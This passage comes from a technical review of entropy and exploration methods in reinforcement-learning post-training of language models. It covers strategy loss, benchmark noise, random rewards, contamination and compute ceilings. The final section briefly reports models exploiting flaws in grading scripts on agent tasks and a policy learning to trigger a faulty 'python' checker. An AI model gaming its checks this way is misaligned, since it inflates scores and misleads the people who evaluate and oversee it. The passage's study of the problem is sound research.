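
When the model keeps both correct strategies, total entropy falls by almost half, but the split between them stays at 80–20, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. That split contributes more to the total only because correct answers are more common. If the model instead loses block counting, the total falls to almost the same value, so total entropy doesn't show whether the model has narrowed harmlessly or lost a strategy.

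Training software usually logs average next-token entropy, which is ambiguous for a similar reason. It combines the averages for successful and failed responses, weighted by how often each occurs. If entropy averages 0.2 in successes and 0.4 in failures, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26, even if entropy within each group stays the same.

Failed responses had higher token entropy in all 12 models the study compared. Harder problems might cause both more failures and higher entropy, so the study also compared successes and failures on the same problems, using 40 to 57 problems per model, each with at least eight successes and eight failures. Failures again had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equality in ten. A method that keeps average entropy high may therefore preserve mistakes.

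### Accuracy, coverage and lost strategies

The same study trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems, once with each of six methods. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to token entropy) and GTPO (which limits entropy growth).

To measure the loss of strategies, the study grouped sound correct solutions by their main idea and calculated the entropy of the groups. The exponential of that entropy is an effective number of strategies. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and an 80–20 split counts as 1.65. The table gives this number as a percentage of its value before training. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, and pass@64 is for MATH500:

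| Method | 3B: accuracy / pass@64 / strategies kept | 7B: accuracy / pass@64 / strategies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 / 92.8 / 100 | 19.5 / 94.8 / 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 31.7 / 93.0 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.4 / 91.2 / 91.1 | 33.4 / 92.6 / 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.7 / 93.2 / 96.0 | 28.6 / – / 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 / 93.6 / 94.8 | 35.7 / 94.0 / 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 / 93.2 / 99.9 | 31.0 / 94.8 / 96.2 |
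| GTPO | 24.0 / 85.6 / 83.7 | 31.4 / 89.6 / 85.9 |

(The 7B result for Clip-Cov comes from a checkpoint before the run failed.)

Entropy did not predict which method was most accurate. In the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored four points lower. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its accuracy on MATH500 was within three points of GRPO's at both sizes.

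Some of this disorder may be noise. Each result comes from a single seed, and the average gives the small AIME and AMC tests as much weight as MATH500, so one more correct answer on AIME raises the average by 0.7 points.

Low entropy looks more harmful when the measure is coverage. GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes and kept the fewest strategies. Every trained model lost some variety among correct strategies, and those that kept more tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models, but these samples are small, and apart from GTPO the models differed little in pass@64. Keeping more strategies did not consistently improve single-attempt accuracy. In the 7B model, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but scored 77.2% on MATH500, compared with GRPO's 71.8%.

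All the training used LoRA adapters, which left the original weights frozen. Training all the weights might remove more strategies. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) found that full training changed a model's weights about seven times as much as LoRA did, relative to their size. The comparison is rough because the two runs also differed in model size and length.

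### The same entropy with different results

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares many methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a control for Clip-Cov. The control ignores the gradients of the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chooses them at random from those with positive advantages instead of by covariance. If Clip-Cov works because of which tokens it chooses, it should do better than the control.

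The study also introduces *entropy-guided reweighting*, which gives positive-advantage tokens less weight when entropy is below 0.2 and more when it is above. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem:

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Random tokens ignored | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
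| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.0 | 72.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, threshold 0.3657 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.7 |
| GRPO with the upper clipping setting at 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |

The level of entropy doesn't determine accuracy. GRPO, the random control and Clip-Cov have almost the same accuracy, although Clip-Cov's final entropy is nearly 12 times GRPO's. Four methods end with an entropy of about 0.2, but their accuracy ranges from 43.0% to 45.7%, and two of them score below GRPO.

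The coverage results again support the entropy view, since every other method in the table kept more entropy than GRPO and had a higher pass@64. With its lower clipping setting reduced to 0.12, however, GRPO kept more entropy (0.047) but its pass@64 fell to 69.4%. Clip-Cov beats the random control by 2.7 points, but three AIME problems account for about three-quarters of that gap. The control also ended with much less entropy than Clip-Cov, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which tokens were chosen from the effect of how much entropy was kept.

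The pattern did not carry over clearly to a second model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy and pass@64 had a positive rank correlation on all five mathematics benchmarks, between 0.13 and 0.59. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was negative on four of the five, though there were fewer trained versions to compare. In programming, higher entropy went with much lower accuracy for the Qwen model (correlation −0.89). All the tests used a sampling temperature of 1, at which a high-entropy policy is more likely to make random errors. A lower temperature might have reduced that disadvantage.

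One comparison in the study supports the entropy view more directly. With the adaptive bonus at its higher threshold, entropy fell and then recovered to about its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose above GRPO's plateau, ending at 34.0% compared with GRPO's 31.4%. The bonus also stayed available throughout training, unlike the bonuses in Jia and colleagues' test. But the gain is less than one problem out of 30, and with the threshold at 0.2 the average over the five benchmarks was below GRPO's.

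The study also casts doubt on the usual explanation of Clip-Cov. In five training settings, the covariance between log-probability and advantage hardly tracked step-to-step changes in entropy, with rank correlations between −0.20 and 0.05. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, but it used the actual changes in the logits, whereas Clip-Cov has to rely on advantages. The formula thus seems accurate when the changes in the logits are known, but advantages may be a poor guide to those changes. A likely reason is that AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's update.

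### The entropy view's reply

Supporters of the entropy view can answer that these results count against uniform bonuses, not entropy control in general. A targeted method can protect the few alternatives that matter, so it may succeed where a uniform bonus fails.

Verma describes the development of a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching over several turns. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The next two versions added a uniform entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was small, the output became incoherent when it was large, and no constant value worked for the whole run. Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse.

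The fifth version combined the higher clipping limit with Clip-Cov. Its entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings, then drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. Over the last 250 steps, accuracy still rose by 8.4 points on one set of factual questions and by 5.6 on another.

In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy oscillated, and Verma concludes that entropy alone is not enough. In a run with a larger model, entropy fell below 0.1 while validation accuracy was still climbing. Verma therefore advises against stopping a run solely because entropy is low, and recommends also checking validation accuracy, pass@k and reward variance. The versions of the search model were development steps, not a controlled comparison, and the plotted entropy curves are interpolated between a few logged values.

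Targeted control has not worked consistently elsewhere. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov both scored below DAPO on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, KL-Cov scored slightly above DAPO and Clip-Cov slightly below it.

The reply also changes the original claim. If targeted control works where a uniform bonus fails at the same entropy, success depends on which alternatives the policy keeps. Losing those alternatives could still cause the plateau, but average entropy would only roughly indicate that loss. The revised claim is close to the view that training stalls because it discards rare strategies.

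### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would hold entropy at the same level in different ways. Starting from one checkpoint, before accuracy levels off, researchers could continue training with ordinary GRPO, a uniform bonus, random token removal and Clip-Cov. They would adjust the last three continuously to keep entropy at 0.2. A further group of runs would use reward budgeting, with a small positive or negative entropy bonus to keep its entropy equal to GRPO's. The accounts predict different results:

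| Explanation of the plateau | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The level of entropy | All three methods held at 0.2 beat GRPO by similar amounts, and reward budgeting gains nothing |
| The loss of particular alternatives | Methods with the same entropy reach different plateaus, and those that keep more correct strategies do better |
| The training objective | Reward budgeting beats GRPO at equal entropy, while holding entropy at 0.2 adds little |
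| The base model | No method solves problems beyond the base model's coverage |

More than one explanation may be partly right. The controls would have to stay on until accuracy levelled off. Researchers could then remove them from half the runs to see whether any gain lasted, which Jia and colleagues' design could not show. Each condition would need several seeds, and each policy should be tested at its own best sampling temperature. Pass@k and a count of correct strategies would show whether the variety the policy kept was useful or only gave it more ways to fail.

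## How well do the reported gains hold up?

Many of the gains reported for exploration methods are only a few percentage points on small tests. AIME has 30 problems a year and the AMC 2023 set has 40, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME or 2.5 on AMC. Such a gain supports a method only if it exceeds the usual variation between tests and training runs, and if the runs being compared differ only in the exploration method.

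### How precise an AIME score is

If a model with a true accuracy of p answers each of n problems once, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true accuracy of 40% on 30 problems, this is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 9 percentage points, so roughly 95% of scores would fall between 22% and 58%.

Part of this error is luck in the sampled responses, and part is luck in which problems the exam contains. Suppose the model solves ten of the problems 90% of the time, ten of them 30% of the time, and the last ten never. Its average is 40%, with these standard errors in points:

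| Responses per problem | Error from sampled responses | Error from the choice of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Sampling more responses per problem reduces the error from randomness in the responses, but not the error from the choice of problems. Two methods tested on the same problems share much of this second error, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. At the success rates above, the sampling error of that difference is about 8 points with one response per problem and 3 points with eight. But if the whole gain comes from two or three problems, it may not carry over to another year's exam.

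Neither column includes the variation between training runs. Averaging four runs halves that variation, but sampling more responses from a single trained model doesn't reduce it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that in one fine-tuning project, changing only the training seed moved the results about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar.

Measured variation is close to these estimates. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested reasoning models on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds each, and most scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across computer clusters and by up to 15 across sampling temperatures. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small.

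### What the reward-budgeting scores measure

For reward budgeting, the size of the error depends on how the program scored the responses, which is unclear. Jia and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B scores as averages over eight responses, yet the MATH-500 scores correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, as do the AIME and AMC scores. If the 48 scores were eight-response averages, each would have had about a one-in-eight chance of matching a whole number of problems.

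The paper's appendix repeats the description without explaining the pattern. If the scores come from one response per problem, GRPO's improvement from 8 to 11 AIME problems solved is little more than one standard error. If they are pass@8 scores, like those for the Llama model, they don't measure single-attempt accuracy.

The gains are more consistent with pass@8 than with scoring single responses. If the scores came from single responses and each had a standard deviation of about 5 points, differences between models would typically vary by about 7 points. The reported gains vary less than that: eleven of the twelve AIME gains on Qwen3-8B are either 6.7 or 10 points, and the other is 3.3. This is only indirect evidence, and the raw outputs would settle the question.

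### Improvement under random rewards

A gain can exceed sampling error and still have little to do with exploration. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a random reward of 1 or 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from these rewards or got worse.

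Part of the gain comes from the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were random. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, so something else must have contributed about half the gain.

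Researchers disagree about how random rewards can have this effect. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, which can amplify behaviour that was already likely. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards but gives no useful learning signal. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards but ended with different results, so the outcome depends on something in the model itself.

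That could include memory of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

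The Qwen model's training data evidently included many of the older problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers, and identifies internal layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily and random rewards did not. This supports contamination as an explanation, though long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in ways that could affect the result.

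Much of the evidence for STARE, OPEFO and MERCI comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Contamination doesn't invalidate their comparisons with GRPO, because both policies start with the same memorised answers. But a method could outperform GRPO by producing more memorised answers or more code, without finding new reasoning. Memorised answers can also raise the base model's pass@k, which then overstates its reasoning ability. Gains on AIME 2025 or on models from other families are therefore more convincing. A useful control would be to add the exploration method to a run with random rewards, to show how much of its gain depends on information about correctness.

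### Weak baselines and unequal compute

Some of the apparent improvement comes from underestimating the starting model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or a standardised evaluation did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured accuracy.

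In *Spurious Rewards*, the Qwen model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and gained about 21 points after training with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model, using settings chosen to suit it. Against that baseline, the gain is about 6 points, although the two evaluations are not strictly comparable. The other 15 points may reflect the model learning to handle the prompt and answer format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that answer extraction alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

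Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under the same conditions. Of the models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks. Training from base models produced clearer gains, but some of them disappeared on newer problems. LIMR, for example, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from its base model's 20.7%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, below the base model's 8.7%.

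They found no consistent loss of diversity either, at least up to pass@10. This is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues' finding, because their base models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

Exploration papers need a strong GRPO baseline as well as an accurate score for the starting model. Luo and colleagues' GRPO run beat every earlier entropy method whose results they collected, and most of the improvement in OPEFO's paper came from making one update per batch. Comparing runs after the same number of steps can also favour the new method, because it may use more computation per step. RepExp's steps take longer than GRPO's, and DAPO generates extra responses to replace groups in which every response got the same reward. A fair test would give GRPO the same computing time and tuning effort.

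Direct comparisons remain limited. The six-method comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* kept the optimiser and sampling settings the same but included no novelty bonus, and a different method came first at each model size. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that papers typically change one component without relating it to other designs, which makes it hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance or only in description.

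### Three different claims

A higher score can reflect better single-attempt accuracy, greater coverage or a higher plateau after long training. Only a higher plateau directly shows that a method reduced premature convergence. A method that learns faster but plateaus at the same level will also score higher in a short run.

The table compares each method with GRPO or its nearest baseline. The number in brackets is the largest k used for pass@k, and a dash means that none of the results discussed so far tests the claim:

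| Method | Single-attempt accuracy | Coverage | Plateau after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | Mixed | Mostly higher (64) | Higher in one study, unstable in another |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Mixed | Mostly higher (64) | Clip-Cov higher for a time, then unstable |
| STARE | Higher | – | Higher |
| OPEFO | Higher | About equal (32) | – |
| Entrocraft | Higher | Higher (32) | Higher |
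| UCB-Con and Batch | Higher | Mostly higher (32) | Higher peak accuracy, same peak coverage |
| MERCI | Higher | Higher (256) | Ahead of a longer GRPO run |
| RepExp | Slightly lower | Higher (256) | – |
| IMAGINE | Higher | Higher (8) | – |
| ExTra | Higher | Higher (16) | – |
| CDE, perplexity bonus | Higher | Higher (16) | – |
| DACE | Higher | Higher (128) | – |
| EAPO | Higher | Higher (32) | – |
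| C3PO | Higher | – | – |
| Reward budgeting | Scoring unclear | Higher on Llama (8) | Higher |
| MaxPO | – | Higher than PKPO (256) | – |
| Unlikeliness reward | Slightly lower | Higher (512) | – |
| G2RPO | Higher | – | – |
| Evolution strategies | Lower | Higher (32) | – |

Many of the reported gains are small enough to be due to chance. Pass@8 and pass@16 are also weak measures of coverage, because a solution that appears once in 200 attempts barely affects them. Only a few methods have evidence that performance levels off at a higher score, and even for those, runs described as long can last only a few hundred steps.

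### Ceilings in much longer runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimated plateaus directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy on 1,000 others from the same dataset. To each run they fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

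where C is the compute used, R₀ the starting accuracy and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Short runs can rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 2,500 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first leads by 35% to 31% after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails by 48% to 55% after 16,000.

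Replacing DAPO's loss with that of GSPO or CISPO raised the estimated ceiling by much more than the 2-point error margin, which Khatri and colleagues based on three runs of one recipe. (CISPO limits the weight of a token's update, whereas DAPO's clipping can remove the update.) A plateau can therefore reflect the algorithm as well as the model and data.

But a low ceiling can have causes other than poor exploration. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, more than most exploration methods gain. One program generates the responses and another trains the model on them. Rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the ratio in GRPO's objective. Increasing the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also raised the ceiling. An exploration method that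 makes responses longer could therefore improve accuracy by giving the model more room to reason.

The differences between algorithms largely disappeared in a stronger training recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Going back to DAPO's loss or to lower numerical precision hardly changed the level at which the 8-billion-parameter model's performance plateaued, although precision still mattered for a larger model. An exploration method that improves a plain GRPO run may likewise add little to a run that already uses a stronger recipe.

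In their experiments, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's or by neither gave similar performance, which suggests that this part of how GRPO weights problems matters little. However, permanently dropping problems that the policy solved at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling. This fits the argument behind reward budgeting that training should spend less effort on easy problems.

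Changing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, made almost no difference to average accuracy. Plyusov and colleagues' analysis predicts that this number affects which rare solutions survive training, but a model could lose rare solutions without a visible change in average accuracy.

The starting model mattered too. Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling.

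These ceilings are extrapolations and depend on the type of curve fitted. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the chosen curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% from the first half of the data, close to where accuracy levelled off, whereas a power law predicted 100%. The study measured average accuracy, not coverage. Whether novelty or uncertainty bonuses raise the ceiling at this scale remains untested.

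### Beyond short-answer mathematics

There is much less evidence for exploration methods on other tasks. MERCI recovered part of the coverage that GRPO lost on database queries, and the unlikeliness reward helped with formal proofs. For agents that act over several steps, STARE improved results on one tool-use task, while a bonus for retrieving new sets of pages gave no clear gain. Khatri and colleagues found that their curve also fitted a run on mathematics and code together, but they left multi-step agent tasks to future work.

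These tasks also have less reliable checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which the original tests for MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the samples that stricter tests rejected. About half of those rejected samples were actually wrong. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. On agent tasks, 13 leading models exploited flaws in the grading script at rates ranging from zero to 22.3%.

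A flawed checker may do more harm when a method encourages unusual responses. In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, a faulty rule did more damage when it gave more reward and when the policy triggered it more often at the start. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A novelty bonus could make a rare trigger common enough for the policy to learn it, and training reward and measured variety might both rise as it did. Papers on code and agent tasks therefore need to report results from stricter tests that the policy never trained on.
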